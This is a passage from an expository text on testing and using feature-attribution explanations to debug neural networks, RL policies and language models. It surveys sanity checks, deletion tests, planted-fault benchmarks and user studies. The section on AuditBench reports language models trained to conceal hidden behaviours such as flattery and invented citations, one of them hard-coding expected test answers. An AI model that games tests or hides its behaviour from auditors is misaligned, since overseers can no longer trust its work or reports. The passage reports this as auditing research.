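Repeating the calculation on the same network also doesn't show whether the explanation will hold after retraining. Suppose one network brakes because of the brake lights ahead and another, equally accurate, brakes because of the closing gap. A faithful ranking puts a different feature first for each network, so a single ranking for both must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this argument for correlated features, and a proof assistant has checked the proof. The change in ranking is harmless when an engineer only wants to explain one failed network, but an engineer who retrains it has to compute the explanation again.

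### Randomising the weights

A network's weights contain everything it learned in training. If replacing them with random numbers leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map can't show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised an image classifier's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. One of their measures was the rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

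Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies its map by guided backpropagation, hardly changed even when every layer was random. An edge detector, which uses no network at all, produced very similar pictures.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose two pixels have brightness 10 and 0.1, and the slopes are 0.5 and −0.8. The products are 5 and −0.08. If randomising the weights changes the slopes to −0.3 and 0.6, the products become −3 and 0.06. Both signs have flipped, but the bright pixel's product is still much larger in absolute value. An engineer should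 therefore compare the signed numbers and not rely on looking at the maps.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation again fell close to zero once the last layer was random.

Adebayo and colleagues also proposed a version that takes more computation, because it trains a second network on the same data with shuffled labels. This network has to memorise the labels, since nothing in the images predicts them. If its maps look like the original network's, the maps don't reflect the relation between images and labels.

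In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, and a random network may respond to it too, so the trained and random networks' maps can match even if the method works perfectly. They built tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as did the plain gradient.

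Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation maps sometimes depend on the network. Even so, if a random network gives the same map as the trained one in the engineer's own case, that map is no evidence about the fault, whatever the reason for the match.

Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. A method that turned the weights into a pattern of random dots would pass, since new weights would give new dots. Researchers still sometimes infer too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed when the weights were randomized and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

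### Deleting and inserting the top-ranked features

If an explanation ranks the features correctly, deleting the top ones should change the output more than deleting others. To test this, the engineer resets features to the baseline, starting with the highest attribution, records the output after each deletion and compares the results with those from random orders. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the top features first.

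The table applies the deletion test to the braking failure. A lower average means that the score fell sooner.

| Order of deletion | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, blur, load (Shapley ranking, tie broken) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Glare, load, blur | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Load, glare, blur (gradient ranking, tie broken) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mean of all six orders | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.18 |

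The gradient's ranking does worse than a random order, so the test correctly rejects it. But the best result comes from deleting load before blur, even though blur's Shapley value is more than twice as high, because deleting blur has no further effect once glare is gone.

Deletion has the same weakness as one-at-a-time analysis when either of two features is enough to produce the model's output. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that the test wrongly counts whichever feature is deleted first as useless. Deleting features in pairs as well as singly helps with this problem.

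Deletion can also create inputs unlike anything in training. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) note in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that blurring or masking pixels produces frames the game could never render, and the network's response to them may be meaningless.

*Remove and Retrain* (ROAR) is meant to solve this. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the test as retraining the model with and without the features that the explanation ranks highest. Inputs with those features missing are no longer unfamiliar to the retrained network, because it was trained on them. If its accuracy hardly falls, the features were supposedly unimportant.

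However, ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that failed. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only x₁, although x₂ would allow the same accuracy. When x₁ is removed, the retrained model uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so the test rejects the correct explanation that the original model relied on x₁. ROAR is therefore more informative about which features are necessary for accuracy on the data than about why a particular network failed. It also requires at least one training run for each feature ranking.

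The reverse test keeps the top features and drops the rest. Stieger (2025) used it on a heating and ventilation controller in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis at TU Wien. Carbon dioxide level was the main predictor of the controller's decisions in both the attributions and the decision trees, which makes sense because it indicates how many people are in the building. Stieger cut the number of sensors by over 70%, and the reduced model behaved much like the original.

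This is good evidence that the controller rarely needed most of its sensors. But Stieger had no access to the environment, so the comparison doesn't show how the reduced controller would affect comfort or energy use in the building. A sensor that matters only in rare conditions could also rank low on ordinary data but be essential during a failure. On standard control problems, attribution rankings and decision-tree rankings each worked well on different tasks, and combining them was more reliable.

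### Planting a known cause

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real failure in advance. An engineer can instead test the attribution method on a network trained to have a deliberate fault, and check whether the method finds it.

It is harder than it sounds to be sure that the network uses the planted feature. If every cancer scan carries a watermark, a network might still diagnose cancer from the tissue. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by also changing the labels. For two classes, their procedure is:

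1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the original image no longer says anything about the label.
2. Add a watermark, or another change, to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the altered images and check its accuracy on new ones.
4. Compute the share of the total absolute attribution that falls in the altered region.

A network that ignored the watermark could only guess, and the chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test labels correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³. A network that accurate must therefore be using the watermark, so nearly all of the attribution should fall in the altered region. This includes images without a watermark, because its absence is the evidence for a negative answer.

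Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of bird. The planted changes were a watermark, blurring, noise, and shifts in brightness or hue. They used the roughly 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate to test five methods: gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input. None consistently put nearly all the attribution on the changed regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a map of random numbers.

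The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, even though engineers need the most help finding faint ones.

In an experiment on text, the researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The networks predicted the labels with more than 97% accuracy, so they must have been using these words. Yet the words received only 8.6% of the total *attention weight*, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to a network's internal summary of a review, and people often treat them as explanations.

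Other benchmarks make different compromises. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) trains two models on the same images with different labels, so that an object should matter more to one than to the other. Zhou and colleagues argue that a network meant to rely on the object could still classify the background from the background alone, which would make the supposedly correct answer wrong. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes everything synthetic. This guarantees a valid answer, but the paper acknowledges that the setup may look primitive compared with real data.

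Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method on a model with a known fault before using it on the real model. For the pendulum in example A, the engineer could train a policy on data in which the angle sensor reads zero whenever the rod leans more than 0.2 radians, then check whether the method attributes the rod's fall to the angle reading. A method that misses this fault is unlikely to be reliable on a subtler one. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the real fault may be of a different kind, such as an interaction between several features.

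### Changing the blamed feature and replaying the failure

The most direct check is to change the blamed feature and see whether the failure stops. The braking system fails when F is above 0.5, and the table shows what happens to the failing case (1, 1, 1).

| Change | F | Still fails? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | Yes |
| Load removed | 1.0 | Yes |
| Glare halved | 1.2 | Yes |
| Blur halved | 0.7 | Yes |
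| Glare reduced to 0.14 | 0.48 | No |
| Blur reduced to 0.38 | 0.49 | No |
| Glare and blur both halved | 0.45 | No |

Glare and blur have equal Shapley values, but if the engineer changes only one of them, glare has to fall by 85% or blur by 61%. A high attribution therefore doesn't measure how large a repair must be. Before rejecting an explanation, the engineer should try several values, including the baseline, and combinations of features. Halving both features works, and it may be easier than nearly eliminating one of them.

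If the failure persists at every value, either the attribution is wrong or another feature can cause the failure by itself. Changing the top two or three features together helps distinguish these cases.

If changing a feature stops the failure, and nothing else relevant changed, the feature was necessary for that failure. Atrey and colleagues call a change *fat-hand* if it also alters something relevant by accident. For example, teleporting a player away from an enemy might also move the player closer to a reward. Even when nothing else changes, the test doesn't show why the policy couldn't cope with the feature, or whether similar failures have the same cause. Shading the camera would stop the braking failure whether the underlying problem was the camera or a lack of glare in the training data.

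Researchers have often not tested their explanations. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about Atari-playing agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 could not be tested, such as the claim that a policy had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

The researchers then tested three claims of their own by changing the game's state, so that every frame was still one the game could produce. They used gradient maps, blurring maps and maps that mask whole objects.

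In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Trained policies are often said to learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, and the maps did highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the policy recognised tunnels, the maps should have highlighted the moved tunnel just as strongly, but they highlighted it less after a shift to the left and more after a shift to the right. This undermines the maps as evidence that the policy aims at tunnels. It doesn't prove that the policy ignores them, because the researchers didn't measure where the policy sent the ball.

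In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent on the saliency maps as the player. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected the policy's reward, and the irregular changes reduced it most, but the maps stayed much the same. So the policy depended on the score, but the maps gave almost no indication of which changes would hurt its performance.

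The last claim was that the policy attends more to enemies as they approach. Moving the enemies nearer or further away had no clear effect on how strongly the maps highlighted them. Checking recorded games would have been simpler and sufficient, because they already showed at most a weak relation between an enemy's distance and its prominence on the maps.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but should not serve as explanations by themselves. They studied one training algorithm and two games, so their results don't show how often claims based on saliency maps are false. The CoinRun researchers also tested their explanation by removing a direction inside the network and predicting which failures would increase.

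### What an attribution cannot show about small changes

One reason to intervene is that attributions from methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can be no better than guessing for some questions about how a model behaves near a given input, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Suppose two models each have a single feature, x. The first is f(x) = x. The second equals 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so an engineer cannot tell from the attribution whether to increase or decrease x.

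The theorem extends this to many features. It covers every method that is complete and *linear*, which here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

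Suppose an engineer uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Call the chance of a correct answer *specificity* for the worst-case model with one behaviour and *sensitivity* for the worst-case model with the other. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip reaches this limit with 0.5 for each behaviour, and so does always answering "rising", with 1 for rising and 0 for falling. Any attribution value can come from either a rising model or a falling one, so the value doesn't show which kind of model produced it.

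The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues show is reliable for sufficiently small changes. In the braking failure, for example, the zero gradient for glare correctly indicates that reducing glare slightly has no effect. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is therefore too broad.

The theorem also concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like that. To find out, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For changes within 10% of a feature's range, they tested how well each method predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better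 on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests were about single pixels, and predicting a single pixel's effect is harder than finding the right region.

Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. Suppose the question is whether a feature affects the output anywhere within a range of width δ. The engineer tries n random values in that range and concludes that the feature matters if any of them changes the output. If the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

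1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, 22 runs give a 90% chance of detecting a change in output. This is one-at-a-time analysis with a guarantee, but it needs many more runs when features have to vary together. For ten features that change by 5%, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability.

### When methods disagree

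Engineers often run several methods on the same failure and get different answers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen some form of disagreement between methods. They mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs. Only one thought the numerical values were comparable between methods.

The researchers turned these criteria into measures. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

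agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

For the braking failure with k = 2, integrated gradients and Shapley values both select glare and blur, so they agree completely. With k = 1, integrated gradients selects blur and the gradient selects load, so their agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different kinds of model and data. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

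When methods disagree, it helps to check first whether they used the same scores, baselines and ways of filling in absent features, since these may have differed. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because each follows from its own assumptions. That is reasonable for integrated gradients and Shapley values, since no experiment can show whether blur's share is really 0.67 or 0.5.

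When two explanations imply different repairs, an engineer can test both. The gradient suggests that load is the only problem, while Shapley values point mainly to glare and blur. Removing load leaves the score at 1.0 and removing glare lowers it to 0.2, so two runs are enough to choose between the explanations. A majority vote among methods is much less reliable, because methods can share a weakness. For example, the gradient and one-at-a-time analysis from the baseline both assign zero to glare and blur.

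*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them, with a setting for how much agreement counts during training. This could make a new model easier to work with, but it can't resolve a disagreement about a network that has already failed, because retraining produces a different network. Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence that an explanation is correct if training directly rewarded that agreement.

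## Whether explanations help people and coding agents repair faults

An explanation can pass all the tests described above and still not help anyone fix the model. To repair a fault, someone has to notice it, work out its cause, change the right thing and confirm that the model now performs better. Most experiments cover only the first one or two steps. Results for attributions also differ from those for other explanations, such as summaries of a policy's behaviour, so evidence for one shouldn't count as evidence for the other.

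### Attributions and planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four faults in image classifiers and checked whether attribution methods revealed them. For one fault, they placed every bird in the training photographs against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network still distinguished sky from bamboo 97% of the time when the pictures contained no animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. All 15 methods detected this. Their attribution maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference based on the background alone, where 1 means identical.

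The other faults were harder to see. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much the same as maps from a network trained with the correct labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). An engineer could not have used them to pick out the mislabelled images. When the researchers randomised some of the weights, guided backpropagation and similar methods again produced much the same maps. The last fault was giving a network a kind of image that was not in its training data. Gradient maps for pictures of clothing looked similar whether the network had been trained on clothing or handwritten digits, so someone comparing them by eye would probably have missed that they ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

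The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and attribution maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings for a healthy network were 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the network trained with wrong labels, they were 1, 2 and 1, but participants overwhelmingly based this judgement on the wrong predictions rather than the maps.

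Attributions had more influence on judgements of the network that relied on backgrounds. Most participants said the attribution maps did not highlight what they expected, and the median ratings fell to 2, 2 and 3, but some people still recommended the network. Everyone saw maps, so the study can't show how well people would have done without them. It may also understate the value of attributions for other tasks, because anyone who knows dog breeds can spot a wrong label without help.

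### Faults that nobody suspects

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew that the background was the problem, but an engineer usually doesn't know what the problem is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class always came with an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class with the cue, and as healthy if fewer than 10% did.

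The researchers tested four attribution methods on X-rays of hands. When an image contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps had similarities between 0.65 and 0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the maps for a network that ignored the tag still had similarities between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. The researchers confirmed the fault by adding or removing the tag and running the network again, which gives a much clearer answer. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

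If the engineer doesn't suspect the tag, the images they inspect may not contain one. For such images, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for the faulty and healthy networks (0.35 to 0.39), so the fault did change the maps. But an engineer rarely has a healthy network to compare against, and nothing in an image without a tag suggests that a tag is the problem. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) likewise argues that the usefulness of local explanations depends on which cases people choose to inspect.

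A study with 200 participants tested this directly. The researchers told only some participants about possible irrelevant cues. A control group saw only the network's predictions. The others also saw SmoothGrad maps or one of two explanations that don't attribute the prediction to the input. *Influence functions* rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction, while *TCAV* tests whether the output depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The table gives the median recommendation from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

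| Explanation | Healthy network, not told | Healthy network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A useful explanation should lower the rating of the faulty network but not the healthy one. SmoothGrad did this to some extent, since uninformed participants gave the faulty network a 3, compared with 4 in the control group. But a 3 means they were undecided, and a hospital that relied on their advice might still have used the network. Participants who used influence functions gave both networks the same rating. Only participants who knew about the cue and used TCAV rejected the faulty network, and TCAV can test only concepts that the user thinks of in advance.

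### Attributions for an investigating language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave attributions to a language model instead of a person. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, and each rule was a decision tree that tested one to four of them, such as whether logging was off and whether a risk estimate was above 70. Some copies also learned to explain their answers correctly, others learned to give a false explanation that named unrelated fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

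The investigating model received ten inputs with their answers and, except in the control condition, one other source of information about them. It wrote down its guess at the rule, and a second model used that guess to predict the answers to 90 other inputs. The table shows how many predictions were correct.

| Information added to the ten answers | Model learned no explanation | Model explains correctly | Model explains falsely |
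|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder with gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model's own explanation was correct, asking for it worked better than using any tool that examined the model's internals. When the explanation was missing or false, the gradient and a related method, relevance patching, added about 3 to 5 percentage points, while the other tools added almost nothing. A closer analysis suggests this is because the gradient scores depended on whether a field was part of the rule, whereas most of the other tools' scores depended more on which field it was.

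These gains are modest. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so the interval for the plain gradient overlaps that of the control. A simple program that took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers did about as well as the gradient, without access to the model's internals. However, the program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and the rule was a decision tree.

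Attributions helped more with naming the right fields. For models that had learned no explanation, relevance patching raised the field-naming score from 61.6% to 78.4%. With rules that used four fields, it raised that score from 34.0% to 56.7%, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A complete tree of this kind contains 15 tests, and the investigator has to know both the field and the threshold in each. Similarly, an attribution can identify blur as a cause of the braking failure in example B without showing how far the blur has to fall.

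The experiment measured how well the investigator could predict a model's behaviour, but nobody tried to change the rules. The setting also favoured attribution, because the fields had clear labels and the rules were short. Zhong and colleagues therefore expect real models to be harder to investigate.

### Other explanations of faulty policies

Studies of policies have mostly used explanations other than attributions. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. In one, Olson and colleagues (2021) masked the pixels that show a Space Invaders agent where its own ship is. They then gave non-experts counterfactual images, which are altered game screens for which the policy would choose a different action. Identification of the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. However, the fault was a single missing input,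 and such images may help less when the fault lies in the reward or develops over many steps.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) trained Frogger agents with known weaknesses, then showed people visual summaries of each agent's behaviour and asked what it could and could not do. Rachum and colleagues consider this the closest precedent for their own proposal. Towers and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of explanation on Pac-Man. Like several other comparisons in the review, theirs tested whether people could identify or predict behaviour, not whether they could repair anything.

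ASQ-IT lets a user repeatedly ask to see particular behaviour by a policy, and in one user study this made people better at identifying faults. In another ASQ-IT study, people who watched a fixed summary from HIGHLIGHTS had more correct hypotheses at first, and those who used ASQ-IT did better only after checking their ideas with further queries. It may therefore make sense to start a diagnosis with a summary and then use queries to test the resulting hypotheses.

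*Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) combines summaries of a policy's behaviour with explanations of single decisions. Three user studies each added saliency maps, reward decomposition or counterfactual images to the summaries. *Reward decomposition* splits the return a policy expects into parts, such as points for eating pellets and a penalty for being caught. Huber concludes that the summaries contributed to people's understanding and appropriate trust, and that reward decomposition worked better than explanations computed after training. Differences in tasks and participants between the studies may explain some of that advantage. The studies measured understanding, trust and satisfaction rather than repair, though all three may help people repair a policy.

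Summaries can also help with systems of several language-model agents. Sheng and colleagues asked 12 developers to diagnose failures for 20 minutes at a time, once with plain logs and once with a tool that summarises the agents' plans and actions and links them to the logs. The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with the summaries and 2.25 without. All three developers who examined a case agreed on 58% of the failures found with summaries, compared with 20% of those found with logs alone. The higher agreement makes it less likely that the extra reports were mistakes, but doesn't prove they were correct, since the same summary might mislead everyone. The developers proposed solutions but did not modify the system to test them.

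### Repairing a policy with rules

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler et al., 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that improves a policy as well as diagnosing it. LEGIBLE first learns rules from the policy's most important decisions. An engineer supplies facts about the task, such as symmetries, which LEGIBLE uses to extend those rules to related situations. It then runs the policy with the new rules enforced. If the policy does better with a rule than without it, the policy had failed to apply what it learned in one situation to another.

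For the pendulum in example A, LEGIBLE might learn that the policy pushes left when the rod leans right and is moving right. Since the pendulum is symmetric, the mirror-image rule is to push right when the rod leans left and is moving left. If enforcing this second rule keeps the rod up in rollouts that previously failed, the engineer has found both the fault and a temporary repair.

Tappler and colleagues found weaknesses in every policy they tested, in six versions of Pac-Man and five driving environments. Enforcing rules raised the average total reward by up to 273%. Rachum and colleagues give this figure for a single driving task and note that it required no retraining. A percentage increase can be large simply because the original policy earned very little.

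The result is evidence for combining rules with an engineer's knowledge of the task, not for using attributions. It depends on that knowledge being right. For example, mirroring a rule for overtaking on the left would cause trouble on a road where drivers may overtake only on one side.

### When the investigator misses the evidence

An investigator can fail to use the right evidence even when a tool produces it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or flattering the user, and not to admit to it. An investigating agent could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

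With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had a second language model write many text openings, which the model under investigation then continued. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

Tools that read or changed a model's internal activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate. On models trained more strongly to conceal, the agent did nearly 4 points worse with these tools than without them. None of the tools attributed outputs to parts of the input, so these results don't show whether integrated gradients or Shapley values would have helped.

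Sheshadri and colleagues examined why good evidence often went unused. One model had learned to write the expected answers into its code for tests it could not solve. A sparse autoencoder gave the agents a useful clue, features related to programming competitions, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In other runs, agents that received summaries of conversations from an automated testing program questioned the model about a third as often as agents with no summaries. In half of these runs, they used the questions to follow up ideas from the summaries.

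Choosing the right explanation tool is another obstacle. TalkToAgent (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to choose a tool, such as one that estimates Shapley values, for a user's question about a policy. It chose correctly for 96.7% of questions, but this figure doesn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone find a fault.

### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would measure repair directly. A coding agent receives a broken policy and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. It can read the source code, run experiments and retrain the policy before submitting a repair. The agent works without internet access, and a separate copy of the environment, which it cannot change, computes the score:

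score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

Each P is the performance of the repaired policy, the policy before the repair, or a policy trained without the fault. The main score is limited to between 0 and 1. Rachum and colleagues would also report the score without these limits, because otherwise a repair that makes the policy worse would look the same as one that has no effect.

Two further conditions make the score easier to interpret, a control in which the agent gets no explanation method and an oracle in which it gets a description of the fault in words. Suppose the broken policy earns 20 points, the clean one earns 100, and the policies the agent repairs earn the following points.

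| What the agent receives | Points after repair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation method | 60 | 0.50 |
| An explanation method | 80 | 0.75 |
| A description of the fault | 90 | 0.875 |

The explanation method scores 0.25 higher than the control. A method that scored 0.75 would have contributed nothing if the control had also scored 0.75. The oracle scores below 1 because knowing the fault doesn't guarantee a perfect repair.

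One of the planned faults affects a policy that collects treasure on a grid. The *discount factor*, which sets how much later rewards count in training, is 0.3 instead of 0.99. A 10-point treasure six steps away then counts for 10 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.007, while a 1-point treasure two steps away counts for 0.09, so the policy learns to collect small treasures nearby. With the correct factor, the large treasure would count for about 9.4 and the small one for 0.98. An accurate attribution might show that the policy responds to the small treasure and ignores the large one, but the engineer would still have to work out that the discount factor was the cause.

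This fault may be too easy for the benchmark, since a coding agent that reads the training code could notice the value 0.3 without any explanation. A high score in the control would show this. Faults with no error in the code should be a better test. For example, Rachum and colleagues plan to train a data-centre cooling policy on summer weather and then use it in winter.

Rachum and colleagues describe a design and three hypotheses but report no results. Their initial work may not include attributions, because they plan to start with the first three or four methods on their list, and saliency maps and other attributions are fourth. The first three are reward decomposition, counterfactual analysis and written explanations of actions.

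One hypothesis is that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. An accurate explanation could do this by drawing the agent's attention to a symptom instead of the cause. Rachum and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary software repair, where adding full records of a program's execution helped language models in only two of six combinations of model and dataset. In a benchmark they also cite, no explanation method helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than it could without an explanation.

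EvalXRL would run each combination of method and fault at least six times, but its scores would also depend on how well the instructions and examples for each method were written. A language model may also recognise a standard fault from its training data, or fail to use a picture that a person would understand at once. Rachum and colleagues plan to compare the coding agent's verdicts with those of about 12 people with software experience. Until then, they regard the benchmark as a way to filter methods, not as a replacement for studies with people.
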